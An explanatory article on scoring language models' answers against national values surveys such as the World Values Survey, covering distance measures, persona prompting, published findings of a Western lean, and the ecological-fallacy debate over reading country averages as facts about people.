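# Country averages and the measurement of whose values a language model reflects

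## How a language model is scored against a national survey

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about religion, family and politics. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tried to work out whose values those answers resemble. Most take a social science questionnaire that thousands of people in many countries have already completed, put the same questions to a model, and compare its answers with each country's average. That average is either the mean answer among the country's respondents or the share of them who chose each option. The researchers then rank the countries from the smallest gap to the largest, and usually use the ranking to say whose values the model reflects.

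### The surveys

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists twenty-five studies that test models with standard questionnaires, nine of which use the World Values Survey. The survey began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Its teams interview a representative national sample in each, using a common questionnaire on subjects including religion, work, democracy and immigration. In the seventh wave, which most model studies use, national teams translated an English master version and did most of the interviews face to face, though the World Values Survey lists the United States among the countries that used the web and the telephone.

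The European Values Study also dates from 1981 and is repeated about every nine years. Its 2008 round covered 47 countries and regions, according to its *About EVS* page. The first country began interviewing for the study's *Survey 2026* in December 2025. The study shares many questions with the World Values Survey, whose *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024) describes how to combine the two datasets into one file, the Integrated Values Surveys.

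The European Social Survey, a separate project, sends interviewers to newly selected samples in more than thirty nations every two years. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys, which cover politics, media and international affairs as well as religion. Its samples usually have at least 1,000 adults per country, according to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys* (2021). Pew then weights the answers, counting some more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population in characteristics such as gender, age and education.

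Unlike the others, Geert Hofstede's questionnaire came from a company. In *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls starting in the 1970s with more than 100,000 questionnaires filled in by IBM employees in 40 countries. He first tried to analyse them person by person, but found that they made much more sense when he compared countries' mean answers. In the current version, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents rate how important various features of an ideal job would be to them, from 1 (utmost importance) to 5 (very little or none). Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page limits the questionnaire to comparing matched samples from two or more societies, and warns readers that their personal scores "do not reveal your culture".

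### One question, from interview to ranking

One item turns up again and again in this research. Respondents see a scale from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable", and say where they would place homosexuality on it; Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) gives the full wording. The World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States holds 2,552 usable answers to it, and the World Values Survey (2023) file for Germany holds 1,486. As percentages of those who answered, they look like this:

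| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 16.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 35.4 |
| Germany | 10.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 10.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 57.0 |

Each row is an answer distribution: the share of respondents on each option. The mean answer is 6.5 in the United States and 7.9 in Germany. (These are raw counts without weights, good enough to show the arithmetic but not an estimate of either population.)

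To survey a language model, a researcher gives it the question and the scale, with an instruction to reply with a number. The researcher can turn the reply into data in several ways. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so where the developer exposes those probabilities, a researcher can read off how likely the model is to choose each option. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) puts each question to each model 20 times and keeps the most common answer. A third method is to set the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, so that it gives its likeliest answer nearly every time. *Cultural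 Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) does this and varies the wording of the prompt instead. Models sometimes refuse to answer, and then the researcher has to drop the question or leave a blank.

If the model answers 8 every time, its answer is 0.1 away from the German mean and 1.5 away from the American one, so Germany ranks above the United States on this question. The overall ranking comes from averaging each country's gaps over all the questions and sorting the countries from smallest average gap to largest.

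The 8 itself is an unusual answer, though. Only about 6% of the Germans and 7% of the Americans gave it.

### Default answers and persona prompting

Before scoring a model, the researcher decides whom it should speak for. A model's default answers are those it gives when nobody has told it to speak for a particular country or person. Durmus and colleagues posed the survey questions as written. Tao and colleagues opened with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and also used nine variants with wording such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". These prompts still push the model slightly towards a role, but they don't name a country.

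In persona prompting, researchers tell the model to answer as someone from a named country or with a described background. For Thailand, Tao and colleagues changed the opening of their prompt to "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", and they did the same for each of the other countries and territories among the 107 they covered. Durmus and colleagues asked, "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" The first prompt has the model play a person from the country and the second has it predict that person's answer, but researchers compare both kinds of answer with the country's survey results.

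A model's default answers are evidence of which way it leans when a user has specified nothing. Persona prompting is closer to a test of knowledge, because it measures how well the model can reproduce what people in a given place tell interviewers. Like a pollster, a model could predict Bulgarian answers well even if its default answers differ widely from them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compares models with groups of Americans, calls the first measurement "representativeness" and the second "steerability". *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers only steering, testing whether naming a country moves a model's answers towards that country's answer distribution in the World Values Survey.

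### Mean, variance and the between-country share

The scoring formulas are easier to follow with a small example, in which five respondents in each of two countries answer the same question on the 1-to-10 scale.

| | Answers | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 3, 6, 10, 10 | 6 | 13.2 |
| Country B | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.4 |

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The within-country variance measures how much people in the same country differ from one another. It is the average of the squared distances between each person's answer and the mean. In country A the distances are 5, 3, 0, 4 and 4. Their squares add up to 66, so the variance is 66 divided by five, or 13.2. In country B, where nearly everyone agrees, the variance is 0.4.

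The mean across all ten people is 7, and the total variance is 7.8. That total is the sum of the average variance within the two countries, 6.8, and the variance of the country means, 1.0, since each mean is one point from 7. The between-country share is the fraction of all variation that lies between country averages, here 1.0 out of 7.8, or about 13%. Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation, and with real samples they also correct it for sampling error. A share of 100% would mean that everyone within a country gave the same answer and answers differed only between countries. At 0%, the country averages would all be equal, and knowing where people live would not help predict their answers.

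### Four ways of scoring

The simplest score is the squared difference from the country mean. Libovický rescales every answer to run from 0 to 1, so that long and short scales count alike, and then averages over the questions:

$$D_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(m_q - \bar{h}_{c,q}\right)^2$$

Here $m_q$ is the model's answer to question $q$, $\bar{h}_{c,q}$ is the mean answer in country $c$, and $n$ is the number of questions. A lower score means the model is closer to the country's mean answers. If the model answers 6 in the small example, it matches Country A's mean exactly, so Country A's score is 0. Country B's mean is two points away on a scale nine points long, so its score is $(2/9)^2$, or about 0.05. The model is therefore rated closer to Country A, and the calculation does not use the variance of Country A's answers, which is 13.2.

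Durmus and colleagues keep the spread of answers in the comparison. They take the model's probabilities over the options, $P_m$, and the shares of a country's respondents, $P_c$, and compute a similarity:

$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left[1 - \mathrm{JS}\left(P_m, P_c\right)\right]$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_m + P_c)$, the halfway mix of the two, it is

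$$\mathrm{JS}(P_m,P_c) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_m(i)\log_2\frac{P_m(i)}{M(i)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_c(i)\log_2\frac{P_c(i)}{M(i)}}$$

where $i$ runs over the answer options. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. A model can score well here only if its own answers vary as the population's do. There is a catch, which is that the formula ignores the order of the options, so a 9 is no nearer to an 8 than a 1 is. Go back to the model that always says 8. Its similarity works out at about 0.10 with the United States and 0.09 with Germany, because slightly more Americans than Germans chose exactly 8. The difference is tiny, but it reverses the ranking that the means gave.

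A third approach places the model on a map. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, named after two political scientists, arranges countries along two axes: from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values, and from traditional to secular ones. It uses ten items: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two indices built from further questions. Tao and colleagues put each of the ten on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sums of answers along which people vary most. They kept two such sums, $PC_1$ and $PC_2$, and stretched them to fit the published map:

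$$x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01$$

Each respondent gets a point, and a country's position is the average of its people's points. The model's ten answers go through the same weights, and its score for a country is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two positions:

$$d_{mc} = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

A model is "close to Finland" on the map when its coordinates are a short distance from the average Finn's. The two axes account for 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so a model can also differ from a country in ways the map doesn't show. Tao and colleagues computed the axes from individual answers, which vary within countries as well as between them. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) used the same ten items and stretching formula but computed the axes from country means, which capture only differences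 between countries.

Wightman and colleagues start from persons. On each question $q$, a respondent $p$ and the model get an agreement score:

$$G_{p,q} = 1 - \frac{\left|m_q - h_{p,q}\right|}{R_q}$$

Here $m_q$ is again the model's answer and $h_{p,q}$ is the respondent's, both now on the original scale rather than rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $R_q$ is the number of options. Averaging this over the questions gives one agreement score per person, and those scores are then averaged over the people in a country. A higher score means the model is closer to that country. In the small example, the model's answer of 6 is 5, 3, 0, 4 and 4 points from the answers of the people in country A, an average of 3.2, so the agreement is 0.68. It is 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 points from the answers of the people in country B, an average of 2, so the agreement is 0.80 and the model is closer to country B.

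That result is the opposite of what the squared difference gave, although the ten people and the model's answer are the same. The reason is easiest to see with squared distances. A model's average squared distance from the people of a country equals its squared distance from their mean plus the variance within the country. This comes to 0 + 13.2 = 13.2 for country A and 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 for country B. The model's answer equals country A's mean, but only one person there holds that view.

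### Country-level and individual-level claims

These numbers support two kinds of claim that sound similar. A country-level claim, such as "the model's answers are closest to Sweden's average," is about a population as a whole. An individual-level claim, such as "the model agrees more with Swedes than with Bulgarians," is about individual people. In the small example, the model's answers are closer to country A's average, but the model agrees more, on average, with people in country B. The one person who agrees with the model completely still lives in country A.

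Squared differences, Jensen-Shannon distances and map positions all compare a model with a summary of a country, but the question "whose values does it reflect?" seems to be about people. Some critics object to using these scores to draw conclusions about individuals, which they call an ecological fallacy because the data describe only groups. Others doubt that the scores support conclusions even about countries, because populations may differ in response style, such as a habit of choosing the ends of a scale whatever the question.

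## The case for comparing models with country averages

An ecological fallacy requires a conclusion about individuals, so a researcher who measures populations and describes only populations doesn't commit one. Norway voted against joining the European Union in 1994, and that is a fact about Norway even though almost 48% of voters were in favour. It would be a fallacy to infer from that result how a particular Norwegian voted.

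Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, illustrate the mistake with a joke from medical research. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have won more Nobel prizes. This could be true even if academics ate the least chocolate in every country. The mistake is to conclude that a person who eats more chocolate is more likely to win a prize.

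Comparisons between models and countries work the same way. Tao and colleagues put the default answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on the cultural map. The model's position is therefore closer to the Finnish average than to the Jordanian one, however much Finns disagree with one another. This doesn't show that GPT-4o agrees with Finns, but for some purposes the country-level comparison is enough. For instance, a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model has moved away from Jordan's average is asking about a population.

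Loney and Nagelkerke also describe the opposite error of treating the individual as the proper unit whatever the question, which critics in epidemiology call the individualistic fallacy. Some variables, such as whether one lives in a democracy, exist only at the level of a society. A person's risk of a sexually transmitted infection depends on how common the infection is in the population as well as on that person's own behaviour. These public health examples don't settle whether values belong to societies in the same sense, but two accounts from cross-cultural psychology hold that they do.

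### Culture as a property of a society

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out one of these accounts in 2014, in *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings*. Many psychologists had defined culture as the values that members of a society share, but the findings in the title showed that people in the same country share values only weakly. Schwartz kept the idea of a national culture but no longer required that people share it.

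On his account, a society's culture is a system of values that exists outside any individual and that underlies and justifies the way the society's institutions work. People experience it as pressure through what schools reward, what the law punishes and what employers expect. A society whose culture prizes individual success will tend to have competitive markets and adversarial courts. A resident who dislikes competition still has to live with those institutions, and so lives in that culture without holding its values.

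Nobody can observe such a system directly, so Schwartz infers it from its effects, including the average of people's answers. Each person responds to the common pressure in a way that also depends on temperament and experience. Averaging over many people cancels out these individual differences and leaves a trace of what they were all exposed to. So the country average is an indicator of the culture even if it doesn't describe any one person, much as the average lean of the trees on a hillside indicates the prevailing wind.

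Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) go further in *On "Nationology"*, arguing that culture is collective by definition, so focusing on individual differences contradicts the concept. They are answering sceptics who doubt that nations are useful units for studying culture, since nations vary so much internally and account for so little of the variation between people. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field that draws people into orbit around a central tendency as they grow up. In the paper's abstract, they acknowledge that other forces, such as subcultures, also pull on people.

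The metaphor of a gravitational field suits some questions better than others. On the homosexuality question, fewer than 9% of Americans chose 6 or 7, the answers nearest their average, while more than a third chose 10 and about a sixth chose 1. A gravitational field would need at least two centres to match these answers. Schwartz's account fits this case better because it doesn't require answers to cluster around the average.

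On Schwartz's account, a country's average is evidence of its culture because it comes from the answers of many people who lived under the same institutions. A model's answers, though, come from training on text and human feedback from many places, so they can match a country's average without having the same cause. A defender of country averages can accept this and still say that the model's answers resemble those that Finnish culture tends to produce. The claim that the model has absorbed Finnish culture would need evidence about its training.

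### What a large sample buys

There is also a plain statistical reason for working with averages, which is that surveys measure them well. The usual gauge is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the average that the researchers would have got by interviewing everyone:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is the square root of their variance, and $n$ is the number of respondents. For the American answers about homosexuality, $s$ is about 3.4 and $n$ is 2,552, so the standard error is 0.07; for the German answers, it is 0.08. The two averages differ by almost 1.4 points, about thirteen times the standard error of the difference. Real surveys interview people in clusters and weight their answers, so the true errors are somewhat larger than this formula gives, but they would have to be more than six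 times as large to put the gap in doubt.

Disagreement within a country reduces this precision only slightly. In the most divided population possible, half the people answer 1 and half answer 10. The standard deviation is then 4.5, but the mean of a sample of 1,000 still has a standard error of only 0.14. A single person's answer is far less reliable, because people mishear questions, hesitate between a 6 and a 7, or are in a bad mood. Akaliyski and colleagues describe a "miracle of aggregation", in which averaging removes random noise and arbitrary variation between individuals and leaves the nation's central tendency.

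However, in this formula a respondent who ticks 1 by accident adds exactly as much to $s$ as one who ticks 1 out of religious belief. The effect of either answer on the average shrinks as the sample grows, which helps when estimating the average. But the believer's answer was not an error, and someone who wants to know whose values a model reflects may be asking about people like the believer.

The ranking of the countries closest to a model is also imprecise. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, a difference too small for samples of this kind to resolve. The gap between Finland and Jordan is about 390 times as wide as that difference. Country averages work well for distinguishing distant populations, but they are least reliable for identifying the single country nearest to a model.

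### GlobalOpinionQA

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 established the method for language models. In June 2023, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic released GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions with answers from people in many countries. Pew's Global Attitudes surveys supplied 2,203 of the questions, and the seventh wave of the World Values Survey supplied the other 353. The researchers tested one model, which had been trained mostly on English text and on human feedback mostly from North Americans, though its developers had also trained it on written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

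In one experiment, the researchers asked the model the questions as written, and its answers were most similar to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, however, it was far more certain than any population. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy. The model leaned the same way as Americans on this question, but much more strongly.

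In another experiment, researchers named one of six countries in the prompt. When they asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the model's answers became most similar to those of the Chinese or the Russians. By the overall score this was a success, but that score can hide large errors on individual questions, such as one about sex between unmarried adults. By default the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%, and mostly answered that it depends on the situation. When prompted as a Russian, it answered "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time, while about 31% of actual Russians called such sex unacceptable and 42.1% called it acceptable.

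Naming the country therefore moved the model's answers in the expected direction but well past the target, and its error on "unacceptable" grew from about 30 percentage points to about 43. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Yet about 31% of both Americans and Russians called such sex unacceptable, so the two countries did not differ on this answer. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned superficial associations between countries and values. A defender of country-level comparison can fairly point out that exposing the stereotype required national survey data.

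In the remaining experiment, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers on the research team checked the translations. Translation did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people in Russia, China and Turkey. Its answers in Russian still resembled those of the United States, Canada and some European countries more than those of Russia. The two kinds of prompt could also produce different answers to the same question, as with one about statements calling for violent protests. When the researchers asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, the model's answer was that the government should be able to prevent such statements, which 57% of Turkish respondents also chose. When they asked the question in Turkish, its answer supported free speech.

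The paper acknowledges in a footnote that averaging "elides the fact that there is significant variability in opinions within a country", but defends it as a simplification the comparison requires. The footnote overstates the problem in one respect, because the method compares whole answer distributions and so keeps the disagreement on any single question. The method does lose the connection between answers to different questions. The percentages don't show whether the 42.1% of Russians who accept sex outside marriage are the same people who would choose democracy over a strong economy, or whether any Russian holds the combination of views that the model expresses.

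### Distance from the United States

In September 2023, Atari, Xue and colleagues criticized AI researchers' habit of reporting that models performed or responded like "humans" without saying which ones. Their paper was titled *Which Humans?*. Psychologists use the term WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) for the people who take part in most of their studies. Atari and colleagues suspected that models trained on internet text would resemble those people most.

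They used answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, again from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, and asked OpenAI's GPT each question 1,000 times to get a sample about as large as a country's. After cleaning, 262 variables remained. A cluster analysis, which groups cases with the most similar answers, put GPT nearest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

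For the main test, the researchers gave each nation a similarity score by correlating GPT's answers with that nation's averages across all the variables. They then correlated these scores with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations. The correlation was −0.70, so the more a nation differs culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers tend to resemble its averages. Squaring that figure gives 0.49, which means cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity. Similarity also rose with the United Nations' Human Development Index, with a correlation of 0.85, and with the share of people using the internet, with a correlation of 0.69.

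The conclusion that GPT's similarity to a nation falls with that nation's cultural distance from the United States needs country averages, because it describes a pattern across nations. The pattern doesn't depend on getting Uruguay's exact rank right. GPT was closest to the United States, but it did not closely resemble any nation in every respect. When Atari and colleagues broke the data down into its main dimensions of variation, GPT was an outlier from all the human populations on the third and fourth.

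The study also used a word-pairing task that doesn't involve opinions. People see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two belong together. Pairing hair with beard follows an abstract category, the more common choice in WEIRD societies, whereas pairing hair with shampoo follows a practical relationship. GPT's choices came closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This result is useful because it shows the same lean outside a values questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence because nearly all the human data came from an online research platform rather than from representative national samples. The statistical argument for trusting the averages therefore doesn't apply here.

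### The cultural map

The study by Tao and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, used far fewer questions, the ten behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, but compared the models with more countries. The human data were 393,536 survey responses from 112 countries and territories, five of which were left out because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. The models were five releases of OpenAI's GPT from 2020 to 2024.

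Under default prompts, all five models were towards the self-expression end of the map, near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4 to Australia, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4o to Finland. Jordan was farthest from all four. On the other axis, from traditional to secular values, the models differed more from one another and showed no trend over time. The closest country changed with every release, so the averages support a claim about the models' general region of the map more firmly than a claim about any one country.

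Tao and colleagues then named each country in the prompt and measured the distance to that country's real position. The results, averaged over all the countries, were these:

| Model | Average distance, default | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
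| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For Jordan, the prompt cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. The average distance after prompting was still large, at 1.57, which is roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. In some cases the prompt increased the distance. When GPT-4o was asked to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The distance also grew for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra, and for Taiwan it rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

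GPT-4o's default answers were close to Finland's average, but when the model was asked to answer as a Finn, its answers moved away from that average. If the default answers had been close because the model had a good picture of Finns, the request should have changed little. The closeness probably has little to do with Finland in particular. It looks more like a by-product of a general lean towards tolerant and secular answers, which are common there.

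Tao and colleagues also caution against reading too much into the result. People's answers to values surveys correlate with their behaviour, but we can't assume the same of a model. Its answers to ten questions may be weak evidence of how it helps someone write an email.

### The same lean in newer models

Later work has mostly confirmed the broad result. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, including the 2025 models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions in 66 countries and regions. They had each model state the percentage it would assign to each answer, then scored the result with a measure that equals 1 for a perfect match and, unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, accounts for the order of the options. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and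 lowest with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). China was among the six countries it matched worst, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company and its model handles Chinese well.

Liu and colleagues' most useful addition was to compare each country with the average of all human answers as well as with the model. This matters because some countries lie near the middle of world opinion, and almost any moderate set of answers will resemble theirs. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia had seemed close to DeepSeek-R1, but they were even closer to the world average. The United States was about as close to the model as to the world average. In their reading, the model expresses something like an average view across countries and is not very sensitive to any particular one. A country's high rank can therefore reflect its own position near the world average as much as the model's position, though this doesn't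 refute the earlier rankings.

They disagree with the 2023 experiment about language. They used the World Values Survey's own translated questionnaires where they could, and found that switching to a country's language brought the answers closer to its population's in more than 82% of 240 tests. For China, the average score with no other steering rose from 0.812 to 0.837. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one multilingual model's moral judgments with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and found that the model's answers varied with the language but still matched WEIRD countries best. The two results are compatible, because a model's answers can move closer to China's and still be closer to those of the United States.

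The map study's broad findings have also held up. In 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad replicated its Western lean with twelve models, though not the models' exact positions. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a country also helps models whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, but still fails for some countries.

Models differ in how closely they reflect Western values. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) compared five older models and found that GPT-3.5 aligned most closely with WEIRD countries, while BLOOM, which its developers built to be multilingual, aligned least. Even at the country level, the claim that language models reflect Western values is therefore too broad, though the evidence supports it to differing degrees for most of the widely used models that researchers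 have tested.

### Which residents?

A careful defender of this method concedes that a country's average leaves out much of what its people think. Zhou and colleagues write that the World Values Survey represents a country's "mainstream views", as opposed to its total views. Durmus and colleagues say it is unclear what to do when people within a country dissent. Schwartz's account also implies that an average can show the culture people live under without showing what any of them thinks of it.

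So GPT-4o's distance of 0.20 units from Finland's average doesn't show which Finns give answers like the model's. They might be mostly students in Helsinki, mostly pensioners in the north, or people with nothing else in common. The model's answers might even be more like those of people in a country whose average is farther away, as with countries A and B in the small example. Finding out would require comparing the model with each respondent.

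## The objection that averages are read as if they described people

Comparing a model with every respondent takes more work than comparing it with a list of averages, so researchers may treat the averages as if they described people. Sociologists did something similar for decades when they correlated the characteristics of city districts or states, usually because they had no data on individuals, and then drew conclusions about the residents. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that a correlation between areas could even have the opposite sign from the correlation between individuals.

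### Birthplace and illiteracy

Robinson took the 1930 United States census and compared birthplace with illiteracy for everyone aged ten or over. These are the counts, in thousands:

| | Born abroad | Born in the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 1,304 | 2,614 | 3,918 |
| Literate | 11,913 | 81,441 | 93,354 |
| Total | 13,217 | 84,055 | 97,272 |

About 9.9% of the immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive, but it was weak (+0.12) because most people in both groups could read.

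Robinson then calculated two percentages for each state, the share of residents born abroad and the share who were illiterate. Across the states, these had a correlation of −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. (In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found that Robinson had used the wrong state figures. The corrected correlation is −0.46.) The sign is the opposite of the one for individuals because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Reading a correlation between group averages as a fact about individuals is called the ecological fallacy, a name Hanan Selvin gave it in 1958.

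The paper also contains an equation linking the two levels. Rearranged, it reads:

$$r = \eta_X\,\eta_Y\,r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\;r_w$$

Here $r$ is the correlation among all individuals, $r_e$ is the correlation among the area averages, and $r_w$ is the typical correlation among people within the same area. $\eta_X^2$ and $\eta_Y^2$ are the fractions of the variation in the characteristics $X$ and $Y$ that lie between areas. When the areas are countries, these fractions are the between-country shares.

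In the earlier example of countries A and B, that share was about 13%. If it were 13% for each of two survey questions, the equation would become $r = 0.13\,r_e + 0.87\,r_w$. A correlation of −0.5 across country averages and +0.2 within countries would then give about +0.11 among all individuals, which is weaker than the correlation across country averages and has the opposite sign.

Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, trace the objection to Edward Thorndike, who in 1939 made up figures for intelligence and living space in 12 city districts. The correlation between the two was 0 within every district, 0.45 among all the individuals and 0.9 among the district averages. Robinson's equation gives the same 0.45 for individuals if half of the variation in each characteristic lies between districts.

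The size of the areas also affects the correlation. When Robinson grouped the states into nine large divisions, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy went from −0.53 to −0.62, although the people were the same. Grouping countries into cultural regions can similarly make a pattern look stronger, even though everyone's answers are the same.

### The average Finn

Brewer and Venaik distinguish three mistakes that people often lump together as the ecological fallacy. The averaging error is to assume that every member of a group has the group's average characteristic. The structural error is to assume that a correlation between groups also holds between people. The measurement error is to describe a person using a scale whose items correlate only among group averages. They were writing about management research, but researchers studying language models can make all three mistakes.

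The claim that GPT-4o shares the values of Finns is an averaging error if the only evidence is the model's position near Finland's on the cultural map. Comparisons between people are much less clear-cut than comparisons between averages. On the homosexuality question, the German mean is clearly higher than the American mean. But if you pick one American and one German at random from those survey files, the German gives the more accepting answer only about half the time. The American does so in about a quarter of pairs, and in the remaining quarter they give the same answer, usually 10.

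The error has practical consequences if a developer uses country averages to adapt a chatbot to its users. When the developer knows only a user's country, the country average is the guess that minimizes the average squared error, but it may still be a poor guess. In the example of countries A and B, guessing the overall mean of 7 for everyone gives an average squared error of 7.8, and guessing each country's own mean reduces this only to 6.8. A chatbot that treats each Jordanian user as the average Jordanian would often be wrong about that user.

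Defenders of averages reply that they are comparing groups, and Brewer and Venaik accept that comparing sizeable groups can avoid the averaging error. But adding "on average" to a claim about people doesn't always make it true. The model in the earlier example matched country A's average but agreed more, on average, with the people of country B.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the countries are. GPT-4o's squared distance from Jordan on the map exceeds its squared distance from Finland by about 16.8. For the model to be closer to Jordanians on average, in squared distance, Finns' typical distance from their own average would have to exceed four map units, which is about how far GPT-4o is from Jordan. Finns are unlikely to differ that much from one another, so a defender can reasonably say that the model is closer to Finns than to Jordanians on average, at least on these two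 axes. The same argument doesn't work for Finland and Andorra, because a slight difference in how much people disagree within each country could reverse the order.

### From a pattern across countries to a pattern among people

Atari and colleagues found that GPT's answers were closer to the national averages of countries where more people used the internet. This correlation across countries doesn't show that the people most like GPT within a country are those who spend the most time online. That guess is plausible, because models learn from text that people put online, but the same correlation could appear even if internet users in every country resembled GPT less than their offline neighbours do.

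In cross-national surveys, a relationship between country averages can reverse among individuals. Kuppens and Pollet (2014), in *Mind the level*, re-examined a study by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener that had found a greater sense of meaning in life in poorer countries. When Kuppens and Pollet added each respondent's own income to the analysis, people with higher incomes reported slightly more meaning. They also point to the study's correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across countries. Reviews of many studies of individuals have found that religious people tend to be more satisfied.

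Correlations among individuals and among countries sometimes have the same sign. In the same reanalysis, religiosity was associated with a greater sense of meaning at both levels. So a researcher can't correct a country-level correlation simply by reversing its sign. Kuppens and Pollet recommend a multilevel model, which estimates the relationships among individuals and among countries together.

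Using World Values Survey data from 2005 to 2007, Kuppens and Pollet found that people in more religious countries thought more often about the meaning and purpose of life. When they controlled for how important religion was to each respondent, the effect of the country's religiosity fell by 87% and was no longer statistically significant. People in religious countries seem to think about the question more mainly because more of them are religious.

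The defence is again that some conclusions, including Atari and colleagues' own, are about countries. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, makes a similar concession for political science, where some studies, such as comparisons of infant mortality across nations, use group data to answer questions about groups. But King adds that valid inferences about the individuals in those groups can usually improve such studies.

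*What can ecological studies tell us about death?* (Neumark, 2017) also defends group-level research, especially on questions about social policy or broad cultural change. But it also shows how easily a recommendation can rest on an untested conclusion about people. A study of Israeli districts had found lower mortality where people had more years of education, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.71 for several causes of death and groups. The study recommended raising education levels. This assumes that the people with less education were at greater risk, which Neumark considers reasonable but impossible to test with district averages.

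Correlations across countries also have a weakness unrelated to individuals. Neighbouring countries share much of their history, so 49 nations don't provide 49 independent pieces of evidence. Researchers call this Galton's problem. In another study that Kuppens and Pollet re-examined, older countries had better environmental scores, but allowing for geographical region cut the estimated effect by more than half and left it statistically insignificant. Atari and colleagues' correlation of −0.70 with cultural distance from the United States is large, but it also comes from nations that share history with their neighbours.

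### Dimensions that exist only among countries

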